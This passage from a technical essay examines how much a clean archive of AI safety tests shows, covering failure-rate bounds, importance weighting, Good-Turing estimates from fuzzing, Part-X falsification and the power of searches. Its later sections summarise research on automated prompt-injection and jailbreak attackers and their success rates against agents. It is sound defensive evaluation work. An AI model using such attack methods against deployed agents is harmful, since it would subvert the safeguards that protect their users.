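Bringing a single cell's limit down to 1% takes 299 tests, or 186,875 for the whole grid. For that limit to hold in all cells at once, each cell needs 937 tests, or 585,625 in total. A finer grid makes the map look more detailed but leaves less evidence for each cell. With 50 intervals on each axis instead of 25, the same budget allows 6 tests per cell, which gives each cell a limit of 39%.

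### Why an archive is not a random sample

A real archive doesn't justify either limit, 0.02% or 11.7%, partly because MAP-Elites doesn't sample from real use. Corso and colleagues treat finding a failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks, and the second needs a model of how likely each disturbance is in the real environment. MAP-Elites has no such model and tries to fill the grid, so a situation that users meet daily may get no more tests than one they will never meet. Suppose one cell accounts for 40% of real use. Its 24 passes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 11.7%, so failures in that cell alone could affect 4.7% of all uses, more than 200 times the 0.02% limit.

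Kaur points out that failures could occur on inputs that make up almost all real use but almost none of the tests. Without an assumption linking the tests to use, a clean run therefore sets no limit on the failure rate in use. Littlewood and Strigini likewise required test cases to represent operational inputs statistically, and noted that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another. Kaur also compared two benchmark sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks.

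The search also looks for failures, so passing its tests is sometimes stronger evidence than passing random ones. Thousands of attempts to make an agent fail can test it harder than ordinary use would. But how hard those tests are depends on whether the scores led the search toward failures, and neither formula for independent draws accounts for that.

Then there is the dependence between tests. Most scenarios in a MAP-Elites run are altered copies of earlier ones, and a copy of a scenario that the agent passed will often be an easy pass. Kaur describes a standard correction for such families:

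$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the average size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within it. If the 15,000 tests came in families of 24 with a correlation of only 0.1, they would provide as much evidence as about 4,500 independent tests, and the limit for the whole run would rise from 0.02% to about 0.07%. Kaur considers it a rough approximation to put this smaller number into the formula, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

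Finally, the archive keeps only one result per cell, the elite, which is the worst case found. If the elite is a pass, every other test that landed in the cell also passed, so the number of failures is zero. But the archive does not record the number of tests. A cell that the search reached 300 times looks the same as a cell that it reached once, and for a single pass the upper limit on the failure rate is 95%. Once a cell fails, the number of failures is lost too, since one failure in 24 tests looks the same on the map as 24 failures in 24 tests.

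Kaur found a similar loss in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. According to the card, the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of bad responses among the 1,640. Nobody can therefore calculate from the card how often a response was bad, which is the rate that matters to a user.

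### What a log would restore

Much of the missing information exists while the search runs and costs little to keep. The developer would need to record:

- the cell and outcome of every test, including scenarios that the search discarded, which gives the number of passes and failures per cell;
- the parent of each scenario and the change that produced it, so that analysts can identify families and estimate the correlation within them;
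- the random seeds and the state of the archive at each step, from which one may be able to work out how likely the search was to produce a given scenario;
- the number of times the agent ran in each scenario, if its behaviour varies from run to run.

Kaur's reporting template includes similar items, such as what counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and failures in that unit, and both elicitation rates. Current practice falls well short of this. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

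Even a complete log cannot show how often users will meet each situation. That information has to come from records of use or a model of it. With such a model, the simplest solution is to stop the search and draw a fresh random sample, either from use as a whole or within the cells that matter most. The formulas for independent passes then apply, but they require the sample sizes above.

### Reweighting the tests

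Importance weighting avoids part of that price by correcting for the biased choice of tests. If the tester draws a situation fifty times as often as it occurs in use, a failure there should count one-fiftieth as much. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, state the weight of a scenario *θ* as

$$w(\theta) = \frac{\mu_n(\theta)}{\mu_p(\theta)}$$

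where *μ*<sub>n</sub> is the probability density of the scenario in normal use and *μ*<sub>p</sub> is its density in the tests. Multiplying each failure by its weight and averaging over all tests gives the failure rate in use, because the test density cancels:

$$\int \frac{\mu_n(\theta)}{\mu_p(\theta)}\,\ell(\theta)\,\mu_p(\theta)\,d\theta = \int \ell(\theta)\,\mu_n(\theta)\,d\theta = P_{\text{fail}}$$

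Here *ℓ* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. A scenario that the tests almost never produce can have a very large weight, so Dietrich and colleagues draw a share *α* of their tests from the suspected danger zone and the rest from normal use. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − *α*), which is 2 for an even split. The ordinary limit for counts of passes and failures does not apply to weighted results, so they derive one that uses the observed variance.

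The researchers tried the method on a car that must brake behind another car. A simple model, which assumed hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, gave a set of supposedly safe distances and speeds. They then tested that set with braking at only 3, so that some starting conditions led to collisions, and trained a statistical model to predict which ones. The error of the weighted estimate shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tests, while the error of plain sampling shrank in inverse proportion to its square root. According to *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an account by DNV, which employs one of the researchers, the result still assumes a faithful simulator, the right model of normal use, and valid statistical conditions.

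Weighting does not help when every test passes, however, because there are no failures to weight. Suppose that 15,000 tests, half drawn from use and half from a danger zone, all pass. The roughly 7,500 draws from use alone give a limit of 0.04%, twice the limit from plain sampling. The general formula of Dietrich and colleagues gives an even looser limit of about 0.11%. Targeted tests improve the estimate when they produce failures whose weights are small.

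Weighting can also go wrong without any visible sign. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove this for a system with two failure regions when the tester knows only one. Suppose the environment is a number drawn from a standard bell curve, and the system fails above 4 or below −3. If the tester centres all the tests on 4, the weighted estimate settles near 0.003%. The true rate is 0.14%, more than forty times higher, because the tests practically never go below −3. The measured error of the estimate will probably look reasonable, since it reflects only the failures that the tester found. Drawing half of 15,000 tests from normal use would expose this gap, with about ten failures below −3, but a missed region with a one-in-a-million rate would probably stay hidden. Arief and colleagues propose learning a region that is certain to contain every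 failure, so that any error makes the estimate too high. That certainty depends on a geometric condition on the failure region that a complicated agent may not meet.

An archive could help to choose the danger zone, since its worst elites show where the agent came closest to failing. Using the search's own tests is harder, because the method of Dietrich and colleagues requires independent draws and a known density. If a search adds noise from a known distribution to nine numbers, one can in principle calculate the density of each new scenario from the archive at that moment, but the draws would still depend on one another. If a language model paraphrases prompts, the calculation is practically impossible, because the same prompt could arise in countless ways.

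For language models, researchers have weighted the replies instead of the prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) weights replies from a less safe model to estimate how often the model under test would give a harmful reply to a particular query. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) cites earlier work that made the less safe version by altering the model's internal activity, which cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful replies with a probability of about one in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and keeps moving the sampling budget toward partial replies that seem likely to become harmful.

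*Estimating Tail Risks* also found that seemingly safe models gave harmful replies to many ordinary, undisguised queries when sampled repeatedly. A single pass is therefore weak evidence even about the prompt tested, and most cells of a jailbreak archive record nothing more. The paper also notes that a good estimate for one query is a poor guide to behaviour in deployment, because users send widely varied queries.

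## Can we estimate the failures still unfound?

The limits in the last section use only the number of passes. A full log of the search also shows how often each cell came up, and the cells that came up only once are evidence about the cells that never did. Ecologists have long used such evidence, because a survey of insects in a rain forest always misses some species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it millions of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each input counts as a captured insect, and the program's behavior on that input, such as the path it takes through the code, counts as the species. In a failure archive, the cell is the natural equivalent of a species.

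### Counting what turned up once

The main tool is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of species seen exactly once, *n* is the number of tests, and *Û* estimates the probability that the next test shows a new species. If 30 cells each received exactly one of 15,000 tests, the estimate is 0.2%.

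To see why this works, suppose that species *i* has a fixed probability *p*<sub>i</sub> of turning up in any test. The probability that the next test produces a species that all *n* earlier tests missed is on average Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that species *i* turned up exactly once is *n p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, so *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* is on average Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. The two sums differ by less than 1/*n*, and *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* can be computed without knowing the individual probabilities or the number of species. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) develops an estimator designed to reduce this small bias.

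Böhme's example is a week of fuzzing on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours the fuzzer, AFL, had run 63.6 million inputs without a crash. Only one input had taken each of 447 paths, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was 0.8 in a million. AFL's screen showed the time since the last new path, which was a much worse guide. It fell from 18 minutes at 12 hours to 31 seconds at 24 hours, although new paths had become about nine times rarer.

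A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many species exist in total. It adds *f*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>) to the number found, where *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number found exactly twice. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. That was too high, since by the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had fallen to 5,408.

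Chao1 could help separate an archive's impossible cells from those the search hasn't reached. The GPT-5-Mini search left 173 cells empty. If its log showed 30 cells with one prompt and 15 with two, the formula would predict that the search could reach 30 more cells, and the other 143 or so would be impossible or beyond this search. The 30 would be a cautious estimate, because Chao1 estimates a lower bound when the search is much less likely to hit some cells than others.

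### From new behaviour to new failures

Böhme turns the Good-Turing estimate into an upper limit on the chance of failure by counting a pass and a failure in the same cell as two species. If a search has found no failures, every failing species is still undiscovered. The chance that the next test fails is therefore no greater than the chance that it finds a new species, which is 0.2% in the example.

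But the zero-failure bound from the same 15,000 tests is 0.02%, ten times lower than the Good-Turing estimate, and it rests on the same assumption that the tests are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, the Good-Turing estimate was about thirty times the bound after 24 hours. Good-Turing gives the lower figure only when fewer than three species have turned up exactly once, and then it is unsafe as an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a search visits every cell dozens of times, and the agent fails at random in one test out of 10,000. As calculated earlier, 22% of such searches would end without a failure. In those searches no cell would have been visited exactly once, so the estimate would be zero. The estimate is right on average over all possible runs, but that average includes runs in which one failure turned up and counted as a singleton, and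 a developer with a clean archive doesn't have one of those runs.

So the estimate adds little to the limit on failures. It is more useful for measuring how much of the reachable map is missing, which the zero-failure bound does not show.

Both figures describe the search's next test, not the agent's next use. Böhme limits his claims to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. His *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of a phone app that breaks only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never find the fault, however small the estimate becomes. Böhme describes the estimate as the chance that an attacker with similar resources and a similar fuzzer finds something that the tester missed. This suits jailbreaks, since attackers can run the same kind of search, but it fits a robot arm in a kitchen less well because nobody there is searching for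 failures. The estimate would apply to ordinary use only if the tests were sampled from the distribution of ordinary use. Böhme's model allows this, but a quality-diversity search does not sample that way.

The model also requires each input to produce the same behaviour every time. Böhme suggests treating a program's random choices as part of the input, which would work for a language model that samples its replies. If the agent stores memories between tests, testers would have to restore the same starting state before each test.

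### A search that learns from its finds

Good-Turing requires the probabilities *p*<sub>i</sub> to stay the same throughout the search. AFL changes them because it keeps any input that reaches new code and later makes altered copies of it. MAP-Elites does much the same with its elites. Each find makes its neighbours easier to reach, so counts from early tests no longer reflect the current probabilities. Böhme calls this adaptive bias.

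To measure the effect of this bias, Böhme ran AFL on six widely used programs, with ten 100-hour campaigns for each. The estimated total number of paths settled within 10% of its final value in 12 hours for four programs and in 48 hours for the other two, which he took as evidence that the estimates work despite the bias. However, he used the estimate at 100 hours as the "true" total, so the error had to shrink as a campaign approached 100 hours.

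The longer run on libxml2, a program for reading XML files, is a better check. After 48 hours AFL had found 6,672 paths on average, an estimated 67% of the total, which implies a total of roughly 9,900. After 800 hours it had found 10,846, and the true total was still unknown. The 48-hour estimate was therefore too low, and an estimate that is too low can lead testers to stop too early.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, gave the first probabilistic analysis of adaptive bias in greybox fuzzers, which, like AFL, use feedback from the program to choose inputs. They proposed two new classes of estimators that account for the rising probability of discovering a specific error during a campaign. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, still describe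 adaptive bias as an obstacle to estimating how much of a program a fuzzer can reach. They set out to test a recent hypothesis that the bias is smallest when the number of species seen once equals the number seen twice. This had been hard to check because researchers rarely know the true total.

Someone running MAP-Elites can avoid the bias by freezing the archive at the end. The search would keep altering randomly chosen elites without storing the results, so every new scenario would be an independent draw from the same distribution. If none of 3,000 such tests reached a new cell, the rule of three would put the chance of reaching one below 0.1% per test, with 95% confidence. This bound would not apply if the search started storing results again, because a single new elite could lead to a region that the search almost never reaches from the frozen archive.

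### What does a flat discovery curve show?

The curve of discoveries can level off temporarily, yet many testers stop when it does. In Böhme's experiment, some libjpeg-turbo campaigns appeared to level off during the first 18 hours and then found many new paths in a short time. One campaign jumped from about 2,000 to 2,500 paths after some 65 hours. Böhme explains that such jumps can happen when the fuzzer finds a "magic number", a code at the start of a file without which the program ignores the rest. A jailbreak search might level off in the same way until a mutation produces the first prompt in a style that works.

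Predicting the curve has the same weakness. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, Böhme's formula predicted 71.7% statement coverage by the fifteenth minute, but the fuzzer had actually executed 83.3% of the program's statements by then. Ecologists advise against extrapolating beyond twice the existing sample, and this forecast reached only about one and a half times.

The curve of failures is no help for a clean archive, because it has been flat at zero from the start. The curve of filled cells can show whether the search is still reaching new kinds of situation. Even if that curve is flat, the search may still be finding worse behaviour within the filled cells, so the developer should also check whether the QD-score has stopped rising.

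Stopping rules are often informal. Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not state how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain, and the company told him that the decision to stop rested mostly on experience. The fuzzer AFL has a rule that stops a campaign automatically once it has completed 100 cycles through its stored inputs and a full cycle finds no new path. This rule would have ended the campaigns on openssl, an encryption library, after six hours, when they had found 1,041 paths on average, but they had found 1,444 by the hundredth hour.

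Newer proposals set an explicit threshold for stopping. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues consider stopping when the fuzzer finds, say, fewer than 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes, and study how well testers can predict that rate in advance. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026), Lee and Böhme distinguish the chance that the next test reveals a new bug from the chance that it reveals anything new at all. The usual rule is to stop when the estimated chance of finding anything new falls below a threshold. A developer with a clean archive wants to know the chance of finding a new bug, but she has no observed bugs from which to estimate it.

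### Does quality-diversity search come with a guarantee?

It has one only in the limit of an endless search. Suppose that from any elite the next mutation has at least a probability *ε* of producing a failing scenario. The chance that *N* mutations all miss is then

$$P(\text{no failure found}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^N$$

which shrinks to zero as *N* grows. If the mutations add random noise that can move a scenario anywhere in the allowed space, *ε* is greater than zero for any failing region that has some volume. An endless search would therefore find it.

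With 15,000 tests, the bound falls below 5% only if *ε* is at least 0.02%. For a small region far from every elite, *ε* might be one in a billion, and the bound would then allow the search to miss it more than 99.99% of the time. Calculating *ε* requires knowing where the failures are. Other search methods have the same problem. *PART-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) describes the methods that engineers use to find violations in aircraft, cars and medical devices as best-effort. Global optimisation can guarantee finding the worst case eventually, but a certifier needs to know what can be concluded when the test budget runs out.

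Any answer needs an assumption that connects tested scenarios to untested ones. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, so nearby loads have similar effects. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme quotes the computer scientist John Rushby's objection that software lacks this continuity, so tests cover only the cases that engineers ran. Böhme avoids assuming continuity and relies on counts of rare species instead. Pedrielli and colleagues' method assumes that the score is continuous within small regions.

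### How Part-X divides the space

Part-X needs a score that shows by how much the system met or missed a requirement. It is positive if the system met the requirement and negative if it failed. For an aircraft that must not hit the ground, the lowest altitude during the flight serves as the score. The method then works as follows:

1. Run some tests across the whole scenario space and fit a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that predicts the score at untested points from nearby tests and gives a margin of error for each prediction.
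2. Run more tests where the model expects to improve on the worst score so far.
3. Calculate a pessimistic value for the lowest score anywhere in the region and an optimistic value for the highest, using a chosen quantile of the model's predictions.
4. If even the pessimistic lowest score is above zero, label the region safe. If even the optimistic highest score is below zero, label it failing. Otherwise cut it in two along a randomly chosen axis and repeat the process in each half.
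5. Keep spending some tests on labelled regions, and reopen a region if the new results no longer support its label.
6. Stop when the budget runs out or when every region has a label or is too small to cut.

The separate models help with sudden jumps in the score, because a jump between two regions does not distort the predictions inside either.

Part-X ends by adding up the parts of the space where the models predict a failure and reporting their total size as the falsification volume. Pedrielli and colleagues also promise to estimate the probability that any failure exists, but they report results only for the volume and interpret it as that probability in their conclusion. The two can differ widely. If an aircraft is certain to crash in 2% of scenarios, the failing share is 2%, but the probability that failures exist is 100%.

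The first trials of Part-X used three standard mathematical functions with two inputs each, with a budget of 5,000 tests and 50 repetitions. On Rosenbrock's function, Part-X estimated the failing area at 1.628, compared with 1.626 from a large random sample. The corresponding figures were 0.304 and 0.302 on the Goldstein-Price function, and 17.67 and 17.03 on Himmelblau's function, where the failing area consists of separate patches. The difference on Himmelblau's function is several thousand times the reported standard error. That standard error measures only how closely repeated runs of Part-X agreed, so it does not account for an error that all the runs share.

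### An F-16 that just misses the ground

Pedrielli and colleagues then tested a simulated F-16 whose automatic system is supposed to pull the aircraft up before it hits the ground. A scenario consists of the initial roll, pitch and yaw angles, and the aircraft must stay above the ground for 15 seconds. At each of several starting altitudes, they ran 50 searches of 5,000 simulations and compared the results with uniform random sampling of the same total size. The table gives the failing volumes in millionths, using the units of the three angles, so they are not shares of the space.

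| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X searches that found a crash | Random searches that found a crash | Part-X volume | Random volume | Lowest altitude Part-X found (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 687 | 679 | −38.5 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 4.89 | 2.33 | −0.45 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 4.17 | 0.78 | −0.25 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.34 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
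| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 11.6 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 |

At 2,338.4 feet, 250,000 random simulations found no crash, while Part-X found a crash in 4 of its 50 searches. At 2,338.5 feet, neither method found a crash, but Part-X still reported a failing volume because some flights cleared the ground by less than an inch. A clean archive needs this kind of result because, unlike a count of passes, it takes into account how close the agent came to failing.

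The size of that volume is doubtful, though. At 2,338.2 feet, six random searches found a crash. If each found exactly one, one crash corresponds to a volume of about 0.13 in the table. Part-X's volume of 3.06 at 2,338.5 feet would then correspond to about 24 crashes in the random sample, which contained none. Part-X seems to overestimate the danger considerably when failures are very rare or absent. Overestimating is the better error for a safety decision, but it makes the number hard to use as a failure rate.

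Pedrielli and colleagues call the result at 2,350 feet inconclusive because the range around the estimate includes zero. They leave it to the engineer to decide whether to accept the estimated volume or run more tests in the regions that look most dangerous.

### What the guarantee depends on

Pedrielli and colleagues prove a bound on how much of the space Part-X labels wrongly. The proof assumes that the score is smooth within each of a collection of regions. It also assumes that the settings of the Gaussian process, which determine how quickly the score can change between points, are known in advance, but in practice testers have to estimate them. The proof relies on a theorem about randomly drawn tests, whereas Part-X chooses many of its tests on purpose, so adaptive bias is a concern here too.

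The bound is also weak at ordinary budgets. For each region it includes a factor 1 − *δ*, where

$$\delta = \frac{\ln\frac{1}{p} + \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\ln n + 1}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of tests in the region, *α* is the accepted level of error and *p* is a probability taken from the fitted model. Even in the best case, with *p* = 1, a region with 40 tests and an *α* of 5% has a *δ* of 0.28. Multiplying across ten such regions gives a guaranteed confidence of less than 4%. With 500 tests in each region, the confidence would be about 72%, and each further division into regions lowers it.

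Extra dimensions make this much worse. The F-16 scenarios had three inputs, and Pedrielli and colleagues left higher dimensions for later work. A scenario for the robot arm with two bottles has nine inputs, and cutting a nine-dimensional space once along every axis gives 512 regions. Part-X used 20 tests to start and then search each region of the mathematical functions. At that rate, 512 regions would take 10,240 tests, which is more than the arm's whole budget of 10,000.

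For inputs that change over time, the tester chooses the number of dimensions. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi, 2017) presents an earlier method, based on Gaussian processes, that describes such inputs by a limited number of control points. In the paper's toy example, the system fails only if the input switches from low to high within a short interval. A search needs at least nine evenly spaced control points to produce that input. With eight, it would find no failures however long it ran, and an estimate of the failure region's volume would also be zero.

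Pedrielli and colleagues also review a partitioning method that uses conformal regression, which bases its margins of error on how far earlier predictions missed. The method gives a probabilistic guarantee for each region it accepts or rejects, but doesn't estimate the score at a particular point. The tester must also decide in advance how to spread the tests over the space.

### Applying Part-X to an archive

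Pedrielli and colleagues suggest using Part-X to evaluate the tests that other tools generate. In this mode, Part-X fits its models to the existing tests without running new ones, and keeps dividing the space until each region has a label, has too few tests or is too small to divide. A developer could in principle give it the log of a MAP-Elites run to see which regions the tests support calling safe and which remain undecided.

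The archive alone would not be enough. It holds only the worst scenario from each cell, so a model fitted to it would predict poor performance where most scenarios are fine. Part-X would also have to divide the space of all nine numbers that define a scenario, because the archive's two descriptors leave out the alignment of the bottles. The score would also need to change, because the 10-second cap hides how badly the arm failed. With these changes, Part-X could plausibly be used on the arm, although 10,000 tests would probably leave much of the space unclassified.

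The GPT-5-Mini archive is a much worse fit for Part-X. Many different prompts can have the same pair of descriptor values and receive different replies, but Part-X assumes that the same input always gives the same result. Extending it to systems with random behaviour was still future work in 2021. Changing one word of a prompt can turn a refusal into compliance, and no obvious measure of distance between prompts makes the change gradual. Because the top score was 0.50 in every search, the scores also don't show how close any reply came to failing. Good-Turing doesn't need inputs with fixed results or scores that change gradually, so it would work on a log of prompts, but it would estimate only the chance that the next prompt reaches a new cell.

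## Would the search have found a failure that was there?

Neither a count of passed tests nor a Good-Turing estimate measures how good a search is at finding failures. A search with weak attacks can run 15,000 tests, reach every cell and still return a clean archive for a dangerous agent. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), by the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo, gives two general conditions for data to support a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the test must have been very likely to produce a result that agreed less well if the claim were false. A clean archive always meets the first condition for the claim that an agent has no failures. Whether it meets the second depends on search power, the probability that the search would have found a failure of a given kind if one existed.

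### When does a pass count?

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, explain the idea with an exam. A high score is good evidence that a student has mastered the material if students who haven't would almost never score so high, but it is no evidence on an exam that everybody passes. They call it a "fallacy of acceptance" to treat a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it.

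Severity depends on the test, the result and the claim together, so the same result can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. For example, the 299 independent passes that set an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate are a severe test of the claim that the rate is below 1%. They are a very weak test of the claim that it is below 0.1%, because at a rate of 0.1% the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been only 26%.

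Another of Mayo's objections applies to likelihood ratios like Kaur's, which compare one unsafe failure rate with one safe rate. The better supported of two claims can still be poorly tested if other claims are possible. A single white swan strongly favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but does very little to rule out 30% or 60%. Similarly, a clean run on the 520 AdvBench prompts strongly favours a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 1%. But an agent with a rate of 0.2%, four times the supposedly safe one, would still produce a clean run 35% of the time.

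Mayo's article answers van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who hold that the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis made the observed data, so the severity of the test does not change the evidence once the data are in. The disagreement matters when a developer searches many times. Suppose each search has a 50% chance of finding a real fault, and she runs ten independent searches with different settings. The chance that at least one finds nothing is 99.9%. A reviewer who sees all ten archives will notice the failures in the others, but a reviewer who sees only the empty one needs to know how the developer chose it. Mayo treats that choice as part of the evidence.

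### More failures, less coverage

A search that finds many failures in other agents may still have low power. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) shows why for Pareto-based searches, which handle several scores at once and favour tests that no other test beats on every score.

One of the two systems Sorokin and colleagues tested was an industrial program that parks a car by itself, run in a simulator while a hidden pedestrian crosses the car's path. Each scenario is defined by the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts to walk. It is scored on how close the car comes to the pedestrian and how fast the car is moving at that point. Sorokin and colleagues first ran 15,625 evenly spaced scenarios, which took about 43 hours, to map where the failures lie. They then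 gave each search 2,000 simulations, repeated this ten times, and measured the average distance from each known failure to the nearest failure the search had found. A smaller distance means better coverage.

NSGA-II is a widely used evolutionary algorithm, and OMOPSO moves a swarm of candidate tests through the space. The last column is for a version of NSGA-II that also scored candidates on their distance from earlier finds and replaced its worst candidates with random ones in every generation.

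| Definition of failure | Share of scenarios that fail | Random sampling | OMOPSO | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.106 | 0.231 | 0.153 |
| Middle | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.326 | 0.338 | 0.243 |
| Strictest | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.451 | 0.438 | 0.313 |

Random sampling had the smallest average distance in every row, although with the strictest definition its lead over both versions of NSGA-II could be due to chance. It also did best on the second system, a classifier of handwritten digits, where each search had 1,000 tests. The diversity changes closed 60.6% of the gap between NSGA-II and random sampling on the parking system and 43.7% on the classifier, or 52.1% on average, but they never put NSGA-II ahead.

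In one run with the loosest definition of failure, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random sampling found 89. But the 429 were packed closely together, while the 89 were spread over most of the failing region. Sorokin and colleagues explain that, with two scores, a Pareto-based search moves toward the tests that no other test beats on both. Those tests form a curve, whereas the failures fill an area, so the search moves away from the milder failures elsewhere.

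The number of failures a search finds is a poor measure of its power to detect failures. A search that concentrates on the worst region will probably find a failure if that region exists. If engineers then repair that region and the next search finds no failures, the developer still needs to know about the other regions, where the search may always have had little power.

It makes sense to reserve part of an adaptive search's budget for uniform random draws, because their chance of finding a failure is easy to calculate. For example, 2,000 draws have at least a 95% chance of hitting a failing region that fills 0.15% or more of the scenario space. If the robot arm's testers had spent half of their 10,000 scenarios this way and found no failures, they could have ruled out, with 95% confidence, failing regions larger than about 0.06% of the space they searched.

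Sorokin and colleagues left out MAP-Elites because it is not Pareto-based. It should not collapse onto a curve in the same way, because it keeps an elite in every cell it reaches. It beat random sampling with the robot arm, but that comparison measured filled cells and the severity of their elites, not the share of all failing scenarios that each search came near. The parking system also favours random sampling, because it has only three inputs and fails in at least 0.4% of scenarios. Sorokin and colleagues expect random sampling to lose its advantage as failures become rarer, and their results suggest the same.

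### Attackers that repeat themselves

Automated attacks on language models can also narrow to a single strategy. Testers often train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever an attack succeeds. Once the attacker finds a strategy that works, it can keep collecting rewards by repeating it.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two such attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which produce prompt injections, or instructions hidden in material such as a web page or email that an agent reads while doing a task. He and colleagues ran each attacker on 560 pairs of tasks, then trained the agents to resist its successful attacks. Against one agent, PISmith broke 69% of the training pairs and RL-Hammer 33%. But when He and colleagues also used reinforcement learning for the defence, the most successful of three unseen attack methods got through in 47.5% of cases against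 the agent trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data gave the weaker defence in three of the four combinations of agent and training method.

Both attackers had incentives for diversity, such as a reward for using different words from earlier attacks. He and colleagues tested whether the strategies also differed. They had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies, and scored from 0 to 1 how fully that list explained attacks of a kind the attackers had never seen. RL-Hammer's scores levelled off near 0.20 for one target model and 0.35 for the other, while PISmith's levelled off or got worse. The attackers had met the diversity requirements largely by rewording a few strategies. When He and colleagues rewarded an attacker for strategies missing from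 its list, the scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. These scores depend on a language model's judgement and a single family of unseen attacks, but they are consistent with the weaker defences.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker against a defender that was learning to resist it, and measured how far apart in meaning the attacks on the same topic were. After 24 updates, the spread in the three runs was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of its value before training, while the success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In one run, however, the spread was 1.66 times its starting value after two updates, so an early check would have suggested that the attacker was becoming more diverse. Tava stopped the runs after seeing interim results, which makes the exact confidence intervals unreliable. The measure also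 compares whole texts, so by He and colleagues' argument it could fail to detect that an attacker is only rewording one strategy.

Narrowing happens only when some attacks succeed. If none do, the attacker may not learn at all. In Tava's method, the attacker learns by comparing successful and unsuccessful attacks on the same topic, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attack failed. About 4% of attacks succeeded at the start, which was enough to begin training. If none had succeeded, the clean result would have come from an attacker that had learned nothing about its target and was as weak as it was at the start.

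### Planting failures

The direct way to measure a search's power is to plant known failures and see how many it finds. In mutation testing, programmers do this by inserting deliberate faults into a program and counting how many their tests detect. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) draws on Mayo's principle in a related way, constructing a test that algorithms will probably fail if they predict something other than what they should.

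Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, adapted mutation testing to agents trained by reinforcement learning. To make the planted faults realistic, they analysed 2,787 posts on programming sites and derived 15 kinds of fault from the mistakes developers reported, such as a badly designed reward or too little training. They built eight of these into a tool that trains faulty copies of an agent. On four simulated tasks, including parking a car and controlling a humanoid robot, the faulty copies helped to separate strong test generators from weak ones. They also criticized earlier work for judging detection from a single training run, because repeating the same training can produce quite different agents. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) found that tests in altered environments could detect planted faults that tests in the agent's training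 environment missed.

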